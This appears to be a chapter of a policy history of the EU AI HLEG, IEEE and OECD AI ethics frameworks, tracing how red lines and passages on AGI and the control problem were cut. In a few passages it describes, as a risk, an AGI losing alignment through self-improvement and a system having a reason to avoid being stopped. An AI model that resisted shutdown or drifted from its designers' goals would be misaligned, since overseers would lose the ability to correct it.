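That list had already become milder. An earlier draft leaked before the consultation. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, compares it with the published draft and reports that the leaked text contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the published draft, the group replaced this with "critical concerns raised by AI" and admitted that its members had not agreed on how far the listed areas raised concerns.

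The December 2018 draft listed five such concerns: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes itself off as human, scoring citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The move away from red lines therefore affected near-term harms as much as speculative ones. It was also uneven, because the group still wrote in its section on fundamental rights that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring, while its passage on scoring as a critical concern dealt mostly with transparency and letting people opt out.

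The whole list had a notice about disagreement at the top, but section 5.5, on longer-term concerns, also had its own notice, which called the section "highly controversial". No other item had a separate notice, not even autonomous weapons.

The section has about 150 words of text and twice as many in footnotes. The group conceded that its long-term concerns were speculative and their probability might be very low, but said that the harm could in some cases be very high. It gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, which might create great suffering in machines and oblige people to give them rights. The others were artificial moral agents, which make moral judgements of their own and act on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group recommended keeping these possibilities in mind and spending resources to reduce the uncertainty about them.

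Only the footnote on self-improving AGI describes a control problem, in which an AGI builds a more powerful successor, which builds another. The group wrote that such a system could lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that the original goals lasted through the process. It added that this did not yet apply to existing systems.

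The IEEE's chapter makes a stronger case while assuming less. It argues that a badly specified objective is enough for things to go wrong, even if the machine is not conscious and cannot improve itself, and that the danger grows with the system's abilities. The AI HLEG's draft started from nearly the opposite idea, that current AI still needs experts "to precisely specify its targets". Members presumably found this reassuring, but the IEEE committee and *Concrete Problems* both warned about imprecise targets. Grouping the control problem with machine consciousness can't have helped, because anyone who found conscious machines absurd had an excuse to dismiss all three examples.

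The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, after more than 500 comments had come in, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The group published its final text that April, and the passage on longer-term concerns had changed a good deal:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | End of Chapter I, on ethical purpose | After all three chapters, just before the conclusion |
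| Main text | About 150 words, plus the notice of disagreement | One paragraph of about 75 words, with no notice |
| Examples | Three, in the main text, each with an explanatory footnote | Five, only as names in footnote 76 |
| How likely | Probability may be very low; the examples seem to belong to the very distant future | Uncertain; footnote 76 adds that many people believe the examples to be unrealistic |
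| How harmful | Possibly very high | High impact |
| Why an AGI might lose alignment | Explained in a footnote | Not explained |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in mind and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |

The April version kept the heading "potential longer-term concerns" and a paragraph under it, although *No red lines*, the article by Köver and Fanta, gave the impression that the section had gone and only a hint in a footnote was left. They were right about AGI, since the term remains only in the footnote in that passage. The main paragraph mentions long-term concerns with a high impact but does not identify any of them.

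Some changes strengthened the passage. The main text no longer calls the concerns speculative or their probability very low, and a request to assess them regularly is more definite than a request to keep them in mind. The footnote also gained two examples, superintelligence and "transformative AI". The second term comes from people who study large-scale risks from AI, so someone familiar with their work may have contributed to the revision. But the group did not name anyone to carry out the assessments, and it's hard to see how an official could have assessed the listed concerns without the explanations.

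Other parts of the guidelines covered agentic risk a little better. One of the ten requirements in the December draft, "Governance of AI Autonomy", called for more testing and stricter governance the more autonomy a system has. The group also wanted systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", a situation much like that of the cleaning robot that can rarely ask its owners what to throw away. A footnote described systems that receive a goal and make their own plans for reaching it. In April the group reduced the ten requirements to seven and put "human agency and oversight" at the top, with a similar rule that less human oversight calls for more testing. This rule applies to an AI agent as much as to a credit-scoring program. It attracted no special notice of disagreement, so members could apparently agree on supervising autonomous systems without agreeing about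 AGI.

The paragraph on longer-term concerns had little influence on what came next. Organisations tried out the group's assessment list until December 2019, and the group published a final version in July 2020. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describes the list as a tool for putting the key requirements into practice. Longer-term concerns had not been a requirement in either version of the guidelines, so they had no obvious place in the list. CSER's announcement, *EU ethics guidelines published*, also lists the seven requirements without mentioning longer-term concerns, even though the Cambridge centre had a professional interest in the subject and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member of the AI HLEG.

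### What the drafts leave open

None of this shows why anyone made the changes, because people with different motives could have ended up with much the same EU paragraph. A member who thought AGI was a fantasy would have wanted to cut the original passage. A member who took AGI seriously might also have wanted to cut it if they needed the group to agree on something by April. An editor might have wanted it cut because they were after a practical document and saw nothing practical in section 5.5.

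Footnote 76 mentions that many people find these ideas unrealistic, but that may not be why they were cut. When a group negotiates its wording, a sentence may survive because everyone can accept it, even if it doesn't give the real reason. It is also unclear whether the "many" are members of the group, people who answered the consultation, or AI researchers in general.

The group dropped the red lines before the consultation opened, so public comments can't have caused that change, although they may have contributed to the later cuts. Dislike of talk about AGI can't be the whole explanation, since the group also softened its language on face recognition and citizen scoring. Industry pressure is a plausible reason for dropping a list of prohibitions, and members have given their own accounts of who objected. It is a less plausible reason for trimming a paragraph that prohibited nothing.

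The IEEE's official reason for omitting the chapter might be true and still leave out the important part, since a chapter can be late because its writers are busy or because its reviewers can't agree. The organisers thanked the committee's chairs by name and suggested that the chapter might appear later, which would have been odd if they had wanted to get rid of the subject, though the suggestion committed them to nothing. Records of the review would be more useful here than the outside comments on version 2, which IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces verbatim, because the people who sent those comments did not decide which chapters to accept.

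## Who sat on the committees

Both the IEEE and the AI HLEG had members who cared enough about the control problem to get it into a draft. The membership lists show who those members were, how many colleagues they had to persuade, and what jobs those colleagues had. The lists don't show how anyone argued, which limits the conclusions they can support.

### The 52 members of the AI HLEG

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018, provided for up to 30 members. About 500 people and organisations applied, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, and the Commission appointed 52 members, 30 men and 22 women. It expected them to attend meetings regularly and work in English, and it paid their travel costs but no fee. These terms suited people whose employers would pay for their time.

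Every applicant needed experience in AI or a relevant field. The Commission gave about a dozen examples, including law, consumer protection, data protection, philosophy, neuroscience and the arts. It didn't mention safety engineering or the study of extreme risks, although a specialist in either could have applied by citing "technological" experience.

The Commission also told applicants that the ethics guidelines would cover fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy, and rights such as privacy, dignity and non-discrimination, so it had chosen most of the topics before it chose the members. It wanted advice on "mid to long-term challenges" in the group's separate policy report, but the timetable suggests that it meant the years after 2020, not AGI. A member who wanted to write about the control problem in the guidelines could have cited little in the list except "safety"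 as a justification. This is good evidence for the explanation that the group's mandate limited what it covered.

The Commission announced the members with their job titles, which a blog post, *europa.eu AI* (2018), reproduces in full. Recounting from those titles gives industry a smaller share than Klöver and Fanta reported in April 2019. The European Commission (2022) gave its own figures for the final membership in answer to a question from the European Parliament.

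| | Job titles, June 2018 | Klöver and Fanta, April 2019 | European Commission, final membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 20 (16 from companies, 4 from trade associations) | 26 (23 from companies, 3 from trade associations) | 23 |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 18 | No total; 4 experts in ethics | 17 |
| Consumer, rights, disability and labour groups | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Public bodies | 4 | No figure | 4 |
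| No current employer given | 5 | No figure | No figure |
| Total | 52 | 52 | 50 |

Part of the gap comes from five people whose titles named no employer: a machine learning expert, a data mining consultant, a technology lawyer, an adviser on data ethics, and Jaan Tallinn, whom the Commission described only as a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa. Counting the machine learning expert, the consultant and Tallinn as industry brings the industry total to 23. The membership also changed, because the Commission used a reserve list to replace people who left. Klöver and Fanta mention Airbus, for example, which had nobody among the original members. Industry's share was therefore between two fifths and a half, and the journalists' figure is at the top of that range. AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group that published their article in English, was one of the first member organisations, so it had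 inside knowledge but also a stake in the argument.

The ten "organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights" probably include public bodies such as the EU's own rights agency, since the Commission's six civil society members and four public ones also add up to ten. If so, fewer of them were independent watchdogs than the phrase suggests.

The figure of four ethicists could defensibly be as high as nine, depending on who counts as one. Mark Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi, Thomas Metzinger and Aimee van Wynsberghe held academic posts in philosophy or ethics. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* adds Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy. Eight members had "ethics" or "philosophy" in their job titles, and Klöver and Fanta also describe Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher, as an ethicist.

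Around 20 members worked in computing, machine learning or robotics, and four had titles in law. Most of the others were executives or represented an interest group. No title mentions AI safety or catastrophic risk; the closest is "Head of Foresight" at the insurance company AXA. Tallinn had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, but his title does not show this. According to CSER, two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also advised the group.

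Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated it. She pointed out that the software company SAP had in effect three voices: its own AI expert, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Smuha, who had coordinated the group, replied that companies had to be included because they would apply the guidelines, and that the consensus rule stopped any one set of members from imposing its views. The Commission added that the same people also had to write recommendations on investment, which required companies of different sizes and sectors.

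Under a consensus rule, industry cannot outvote everyone else, but a few determined members from any group can keep a sentence out by refusing to agree to it. This matters for the red lines, which many companies had a reason to resist. It also matters for the control problem, though the people who refused there were not necessarily from companies.

### The IEEE, the OECD and Montréal

The IEEE's initiative was much larger and looser. Its organisers launched it in April 2016 "to move beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology, as the IEEE put it. Within months they gave superintelligence its own committee, though that stated aim sounds unwelcoming to anyone worried about the subject. The initiative grew from about 100 contributors for version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* to more than 250 for version 2, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India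 and Brazil. By the First Edition, the organisers counted over a thousand.

Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee on AGI and superintelligence, and both dealt with the risks of such systems in their jobs. Bourgon was chief operating officer of MIRI, according to biographies published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), and Mallah worked for that institute. Mallah also had one of the 17 seats on the executive committee that ran the whole initiative, so the subject had at least one advocate there.

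The OECD's expert group, AIGO, met in 2018 and 2019 and had more than 50 members. According to CAIDP, a policy research centre, its chair was Wonki Min, who was also a vice minister at South Korea's science ministry. The group included independent experts and representatives of member states, whose governments would then have to adopt the principles, and 42 countries did. A sentence on AGI would have needed the approval of national delegations as well as the experts, and the principles they agreed on are short and abstract.

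The Montréal Declaration drew on a wider and less expert group. A team at the University of Montréal, led by the political philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, consulted more than 500 people, many of them ordinary citizens, in workshops built around imagined cases in areas such as health care, justice and work. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI, helped to develop the declaration. It has a principle of prudence, but nothing about systems that resist correction. In this case, broader participation did not produce a text with more about the control problem, though the workshop cases were about other subjects.

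### The same people in several rooms

The *AI4People* framework (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) has 13 authors. Four of them, Luciano Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, sat on the European Commission's AI HLEG. Chatila, Dignum and Rossi also sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative, which Chatila chaired. A fifth, Robert Madelin, had once run the Commission department that selected the AI HLEG's members, according to AI4People's list of staff and advisers. A sixth, Effy Vayena, was one of the three researchers who counted the themes in 84 guidelines.

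The committees also had smaller clusters. Dignum and van Wynsberghe came from the same faculty, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). They founded an organisation called ALLAI with Catelijne Muller, another member of the AI HLEG. In *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day*, ALLAI celebrated all three founders' part in the guidelines.

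Few people in Europe in 2018 had a reputation in both AI and ethics, and every new committee wanted some of them, so the same people could end up on several committees without anyone planning it.

Overlapping membership can spread one set of categories quite easily. A new group has a deadline, so it starts from existing texts. A member who helped write one of them can explain it, answer objections and assure the others that another body has accepted it. The group borrows that text's headings and divides the work by heading, so nobody is assigned a subject that lacks one.

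The ideas of the European Group on Ethics, the Commission's standing advisers on science and technology, reached the AI HLEG both directly and through AI4People. The Commission had told the AI HLEG to build on the advisers' work, and one of their representatives presented their statement on AI at the group's first meeting, in June 2018, according to Smuha. AI4People had also drawn on the advisers' work, and the AI HLEG used AI4People's synthesis for the December draft. The advisers and AI4People may therefore have looked like two independent sources. Some of the AI HLEG's members then joined the OECD's group, which adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI". In June 2019 the G20 governments endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

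Smuha thought this spread confirmed "the soundness of the framework". The confirmation is weak, because the committees did not work independently. They shared sources, some of the same people were involved at several stages, and the Commission itself was a member of the OECD's group.

The overlap in membership does not explain why the control problem was not carried over from the IEEE's work into AI4People and the AI HLEG. Chatila, Dignum and Rossi must have known about the problem, since they helped run an IEEE initiative that had a committee on it. Rossi had even received one of the research grants that followed the 2015 open letter, for work on safety constraints and ethical principles in collective decisions. They could have brought the IEEE's chapter on the subject to the later groups as easily as anything else. Shared membership can explain why the texts are similar, but the choice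 of categories depended on what these three and their colleagues had learned to treat as a problem.

### What each discipline counted as a problem

Medical ethics starts from a professional who treats a patient, and the patient can be told the risks and can refuse. If the treatment is experimental, a review board examines the plan beforehand. This approach works well for a hospital's diagnostic program or a bank's scoring system, which affects an identifiable person. It is harder to apply to an agent whose mistakes affect people nobody had thought of as its subjects, such as everyone connected to a power grid. The idea of a review board still applies, and the IEEE's AGI committee recommended one.

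Nobody on the AI HLEG had a title in medicine or medical ethics. The group took the medical categories from AI4People's text, but by April 2019 it had dropped beneficence and kept four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha lists beneficence and AGI among the group's most disputed topics.

A typical problem in human rights and data protection law involves a person with a right, an organisation with a duty, and a remedy if the organisation fails. The AI HLEG based its guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Smuha describes this as an important step towards common ground. Members who disagreed about ethics could all accept a charter that already bound the EU's institutions. But someone who looks for problems in this way will look for a person with a complaint, and nobody has a complaint about a catastrophe that hasn't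 happened. Lawyers can address future disasters by writing rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and the right to life can oblige a state to prevent foreseeable ones. The rights that the Commission named in its call, however, were privacy, data protection, dignity, consumer protection and non-discrimination, which point towards individual cases.

Engineers who write standards want a property that somebody can measure and an inspector can certify. By 2019 the IEEE had 14 standards projects on ethical matters under way. The organisers credited eight of them to the committees behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, including four to the committee on personal data but none to the committee on AGI. This is roughly what one would expect, because a standard for handling employees' data can list what an employer must record and disclose, but nothing comparable existed for the control problem.

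The closest project was P7009, on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, which the IEEE's Reliability Society supported. The project's members planned procedures for measuring a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong". This work did address agentic risk, and could be used for a supermarket's automatic ordering system, for example. But it treated the danger as a breakdown, while the AGI committee was also worried about a system that works exactly as built and has a reason to avoid being stopped.

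Researchers on fairness in machine learning had a problem that was especially easy to measure. They could take a program's past scores, divide the people by race or sex, and compare the error rates, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. A different group of IEEE members was turning this method into a standard, P7003, with benchmarks and rules for choosing test data. The method needs a record of many similar decisions. An agent doing a new task in a new order leaves no such record until it has acted, and a catastrophe might provide only one case to study.

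The same words could also mean different things to different committees. In version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a committee on embedding values listed the evaluation of "value alignment" among its issues. Its members wanted designers to identify the norms of a particular community, such as a hospital's staff and patients, build them into a system, and check that the system's norms matched the community's. The committee on AGI worried that a system might pursue something other than what its designers had stated, whichever community's norms they had chosen. A reader could easily have concluded that one committee had dealt with the other's subject. The IEEE gave each committee its own section, which kept both questions in the document.

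These habits of mind were useful because they came with methods, case law and people who could be held to account, and because most harms from AI in 2018 fitted at least one of them. All of them would have led a committee to spend its time on systems that make decisions about individuals.

### Who was missing

Researchers who reviewed the first-wave frameworks noticed other absences before they noticed the lack of control specialists. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found no text from an African or South American country and warned that the debate might neglect local knowledge and cultural differences. The AI HLEG was a European body, so one would expect it to appoint Europeans. Most OECD members are rich countries, although six non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Colombia, adopted its principles. The IEEE had members in more places, but the Indian, Chinese and Brazilian experts it mentions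 joined after version 1 had set the chapter headings.

Few people affected by AI systems sat on the committees themselves. The AI HLEG had representatives of consumers, trade unions and blind people, but nobody was there because, for example, a program had wrongly refused them a benefit or because they labelled data for a living. Pachl complained instead that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

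Wider membership probably would not have added the control problem to the frameworks. In their own texts, campaigners for affected groups wrote about discrimination and surveillance, as Amnesty International and Access Now did in the Toronto Declaration. Their absence from the committees better explains other gaps, such as the omission of data labellers' pay. But it would be unfair to conclude that groups not on the committees care only about near-term harm, since hardly anyone had asked them.

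Later bodies drew members from more countries. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists people from Brazil, Pakistan and several other countries that had little part in the first frameworks. It also lists people from the earlier circle, including Dignum, and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who had helped with the IEEE initiative's global coordination.

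### Advocates in the room

Committee membership predicts well whether a committee would raise the control problem. At the IEEE, a committee chaired by people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute wrote a chapter on it. The AI HLEG's members included Tallinn, and Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger and others had written about long-term risks in the draft. Membership is much worse at predicting the cuts, because the advocates were still on the committees when the cuts came.

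The two sides did not divide by employer or discipline either. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the divisions among members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Klöver and Fanta name Floridi and Dignum as opponents of the passage on long-term risks, so the philosophy professors were on both sides of it. This counts against the view that more philosophers would have kept the subject in. It also counts against the view that companies kept it out, though company members may have been glad to leave the argument to the academics.

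The advocates were few, and how much this mattered depended on each body's rules. It mattered little in the IEEE's first two versions, where each committee had its own chapter, and the advocates got a full one. In the AI HLEG, some 50 people had to agree to a passage, or at least not fight it, and the result was a short paragraph. Once the IEEE's organisers wanted a consensus text of their own, they began to review chapters for maturity, consistency with the IEEE's policies, and its need to remain neutral in areas where it might later be active. The AGI chapter did not get through this review in time. Two cases can't prove that the procedure was decisive, but they fit that explanation better than the explanation that the advocates were simply absent.

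Any member of the AI HLEG could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but according to Smuha, nobody did. Tallinn and Metzinger may have been satisfied with the short paragraph, or may have decided that the rest of the document mattered more than protesting one passage.

Privacy, by comparison, became one of the seven requirements even though, if Pachl was right, the group had no academic specialist in it. The Commission had named privacy in the call, the new data protection law had just come into force, and every company in the group already employed someone to deal with it. The control problem had an informed advocate in the group but none of that support outside it. Who attends may hardly matter for a subject already on an institution's agenda, but a new subject depends on a few people who happen to attend and on how hard they are willing to press for it.

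These arguments apply only to bodies that published their membership. Many first-wave frameworks came from companies that named no drafters. In those cases, the simplest version of the explanation, that nobody present had thought about the control problem, could still be true.

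## What organisers and members said about the choices

Several people who worked on the AI HLEG's guidelines have said publicly how the group came to make its two most disputed cuts, which were dropping its red lines and shortening its passage on longer-term concerns such as AGI. The members who spoke out blamed technology companies for the loss of the red lines, but Klöver and Fanta named two professors as responsible for the shortened passage.

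### Who opposed the red lines

The main account comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of deciding which uses of AI should be non-negotiable. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that many industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the entire document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC gave them much the same account, and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was deleted.

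Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment to them, but she did answer *Wired* for a May 2019 article, which also appears as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. She said that the group's work had been balanced, and that the aim was "not to stop European innovation and welfare" but also to avoid misuse. The same article quotes a public comment on the December draft from Microsoft, which Digitaleurope represented in the group. Microsoft wrote that the group had "taken the right approach" in calling these uses concerns instead of red lines. So at least one large company preferred the milder wording, but its comment came after the change and doesn't show that Microsoft had anything to do with it.

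Metzinger was not a neutral source, since the others had rejected his own list. He also represented the European University Association on the group. According to *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, he had asked for a chair in the applied ethics of AI at every European university. Moving the debate from companies to universities, as he recommended, would have benefited the institutions he represented.

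But Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, and in the 2021 interview he granted that the companies had one good argument, which was that strict ethical standards could drive research to countries with lax ones. Critics call this "ethics shopping", and Molavi (2019), in a law journal, took the danger seriously but still argued for effective red lines. Pachl's organisation supported the guidelines as a first step, according to ANEC's *AI ethic guidance a first step*. The two members' agreement, together with Microsoft's comment, makes the accusation against industry fairly credible, but industry was not united, since Bergmann himself worked for a company.

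Members also had reasons unrelated to profit. Metzinger recalled that many members wanted restrictions on autonomous weapons, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. That position is reasonable in the EU, where defence is mostly a national responsibility. Metzinger said the arms lobby kept weapons out of the EU's later draft law on AI, but he gave no evidence for this in the interview.

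His complaint that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable principles was a little too strong. As Smuha points out, the group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system with no ethically acceptable trade-off "should not proceed in that form". But developers must work out for themselves which systems those are, whereas the red lines were meant to identify them.

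### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger described the episode as ethics washing. He did much to spread the term, which Wagner's 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* had already used. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he accused companies of building an "industry" of it. He later said that companies had openly threatened to leave Europe if regulation began, and that Huawei, Google and others had made philosophers friendly offers to include them in their ethics washing.

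Christiane Woopen, who chaired the European Group on Ethics, raised a related concern before the guidelines were finished. In a letter to the Commission's president, quoted in Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019), she wrote that the early work "appears to assume technological mastery to be an end in itself". Her group also advised the Commission on AI ethics, so it was to some extent competing with the group she criticised.

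Smuha, who had coordinated the AI HLEG for the Commission, thought the charge was misdirected. The Commission had told the group to write non-binding guidelines, and expert groups have no power to write binding rules. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. When people raised the suspicion during the consultation, the group emphasised that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and set up a small legal task force to remove wording that confused ethics with law. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that asked the Commission to consider binding rules, including compulsory audits and advance oversight for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives.

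The June recommendations are the best part of this defence, because a group that existed only to prevent legislation would hardly have asked for it. They do not fully answer the charge of delay. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018, for fear of finishing the guidelines late. That delayed legislation by some months at most. The Commission itself caused the larger delay afterwards. Its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office, but in February 2020 the Commission published a discussion paper instead. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

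The charge may hold for the red lines, but it does little to explain the cuts to the passage on AGI. Experts could not agree about AGI, so a company that wanted to prolong a debate would have had good reason to keep the passage.

### Who opposed the longer-term concerns

Klöver and Fanta wrote that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw from the group if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. This claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Their article names no source for it and has no comment from either professor, although it does mention that Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on the red lines. Metzinger, whom they interviewed, had helped write the passage, so the claim may have come from the losing side.

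| | Red lines | Longer-term concerns |
|---|---|---|
| When the group made the cut | Before it published the December 2018 draft | Between that draft and the text of April 2019 |
| What remained | A list of "critical concerns" | A short paragraph and a footnote |
| Who reportedly wanted it | Industry representatives, Digitaleurope above all | Dignum and Floridi |
| Who said so | Metzinger and Pachl, on the record | Klöver and Fanta, without giving a source |

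Metzinger's newspaper article of April 2019 made the two cuts harder to tell apart. He wrote that the substance of the guidelines on "long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies has been destroyed". Because the article was largely about industry's influence, most readers would have assumed that industry had destroyed all of it. In the extracts published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", although a paragraph on those risks had survived.

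Floridi had published his reasons for dismissing superintelligence three years earlier, in *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He disagreed both with "Singularitarians", who believe that machines far more intelligent than people will probably appear in the foreseeable future and may come to dominate humanity, and with "AItheists", who believe that computers can never really think. He accepted that truly intelligent machines are logically possible, but he considered them utterly implausible and thought that logical possibility alone was no reason to worry. He also didn't think progress on narrow tasks was leading towards them, just as climbing to the top of a tree is not a small step towards the Moon. He objected that the subject distracts people in rich countries from real evils, and he thought the serious risk was that people would misuse digital technology.

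Russell and colleagues compared safety research with insuring a house against fire. Floridi in effect denied that there was a risk worth insuring against. Homeowners know that other houses have burned down, but Floridi saw nothing in computer science heading towards superintelligence. If he was right, a passage on AGI would have made official guidelines look less serious and protected nobody. His argument applies much less to agentic risk in general, which does not depend on superintelligence.

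In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Dignum treats AI systems as artefacts and holds the people who design and use them responsible for what the systems do. Anyone with that view has a reason to dislike a passage on "artificial moral agents", since it might encourage people to blame machines instead. This is only an inference from her general position, and it doesn't show that she threatened to leave.

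In October 2017 Metzinger gave a lecture at the European Parliament that became *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, which proposed that the EU ban research that might create conscious machines. This may be why artificial consciousness was the first example in the December draft. But he told Klöver and Fanta that such scenarios were very unlikely, so his view of their probability was fairly close to that of his opponents. They disagreed largely about whether the guidelines should cover a very unlikely danger at all.

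### How the group handled the split

Smuha's account of this dispute is unflattering, although she had a reason to present the group's procedure favourably. She calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant" case of conflicting opinions among the more than 500 consultation comments, and writes that the group's members were divided in the same way. No other point caused as much discussion, and members were still arguing about it in the last hour of their last meeting, in March 2019.

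Members thus gave the subject more attention than they gave many topics that got their own section. They may well have run out of time to settle it, because the final text was due that same month.

According to Smuha, most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were examples of such risks.

Drafting by consensus handles a split of this kind differently from voting. Suppose that in a group of fifty, ten members want a passage on AGI, ten cannot accept one, and thirty don't much mind. The thirty would decide a vote, but they hardly matter under consensus, because the drafter has to find words that both sets of ten will sign. It is easiest to keep the general statement that everyone accepts and delete the examples that the opponents object to. If the supporters insist on the examples, the drafter can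 put them somewhere inconspicuous and add that other members disagree. The final text of April 2019 has all of these features.

The consensus rule did not force the group to cut anything. According to Smuha, the consensus applied to the document as a whole, and a statement on its first page makes clear that members did not necessarily agree with every sentence. That statement could have covered the December passage too, but it would not have satisfied a member prepared to leave. If Dignum and Floridi did threaten to leave, the threat would have carried unusual weight, because the group had few ethicists and could not easily have published ethics guidelines just after losing two of its best-known academics. Metzinger could have applied the same pressure from the other side, but he signed the document.

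Metzinger did try to save more of the text by redrafting it. The day after the guidelines came out, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger had worked together on some passages towards the end, but without success in the final version. Häggström did not say what the passages were about, and he agreed with Metzinger about industry's influence, so he was not a neutral observer. If any of the passages dealt with advanced AI, the group had people willing to write about it.

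### What outsiders asked for

People on the same side of the dispute sometimes gave quite different reasons in their consultation responses. The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contained the harshest criticism of the passage on AGI. The centre is a think tank in Washington and Brussels that promotes the use of data and AI. Its staff called the longer-term concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and wanted the group to leave them out. They quoted the head of a robotics company, who thought a scientist was as likely to accidentally build Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, as to accidentally build the space station from Lego. If the group kept the section, the centre's staff wanted it to add another on the long-term benefits of AI.

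Their other comments suggest why a body friendly to industry would oppose a passage that prohibited nothing. They thought the whole draft was too negative about AI, and that this would make the public less willing to accept it, slow its adoption and put students off careers in the field. They also wanted the group to drop transparency and explainability as requirements. On this view, a paragraph about AGI is bad publicity, which a company may object to even if the paragraph requires nothing of it. So academics were not the only people who wanted the passage removed, though nothing shows that this response influenced the final text.

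The Conference of European Churches' *Comments on Draft Ethics Guidelines on AI* (2019) took the opposite view. The churches regarded the longer-term consequences as a matter of human nature that went beyond law and injustice, especially on artificial consciousness and moral decision-making, so they wanted religions to take part in the discussion. This supported the section but not its discussion of the control problem, and it would not have persuaded an engineer who already thought the section was metaphysics.

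The European Humanist Federation was a similar sort of ally in its *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*. It found it "highly alarming" that the group could not agree on such basic threats, and suspected that economic interests were to blame. But under the heading "Long term risks", it wrote mostly about past incidents, such as Google's software labelling a photograph of a Black couple as gorillas and Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist messages within a day of its release. The federation wanted people to keep control of AI whenever lives were in danger, but it did not discuss why that might be difficult.

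Three comments are too few to show which side was larger. They do show how little the supporters of the section had in common.

### A reluctance to sound alarming

CSER, the existential risk centre at Cambridge, was well placed to defend the passage on AGI, but its researchers' detailed submission did not mention AGI. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group*, Avin and Belfield concentrated on robustness and safety. They argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it was reliable, able to withstand attack and safe for the people on it, and that the same was true of AI. They wanted these two requirements to stand apart from the others. In April the expert group combined them into a single requirement, "technical robustness and safety".

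Avin and Belfield drew most of their proposals from a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI over the following five years. They suggested:

- mathematical proofs that a system will behave as its designers intended
- security features in AI chips
- "red teams" of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses
- confidential reporting of flaws, and protection for whistleblowers
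- an assessment of the risks before researchers publish work in sensitive areas
- access to powerful systems through a central provider, which could limit harmful uses
- monitoring of hardware and other inputs to AI, as governments already monitor nuclear material

Several of these would be useful against catastrophic risk, and none requires belief in AGI. Avin and Belfield also asked for more careful stories about AI. They thought the "robot apocalypse" and "automation boon" stories both had obvious shortcomings, and suggested describing AI as a dual-use technology instead.

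They may have said nothing about AGI because they were answering the group's request for suggestions of further methods. They may also have thought misuse was more urgent, expected officials to be more receptive to the language of computer security, or left Tallinn to make the case inside the group. Their submission gave the members who wanted to keep the passage nothing to quote in its defence. Their silence is some of the clearest evidence for the explanation that the people most worried about the control problem put little public pressure on the committees.

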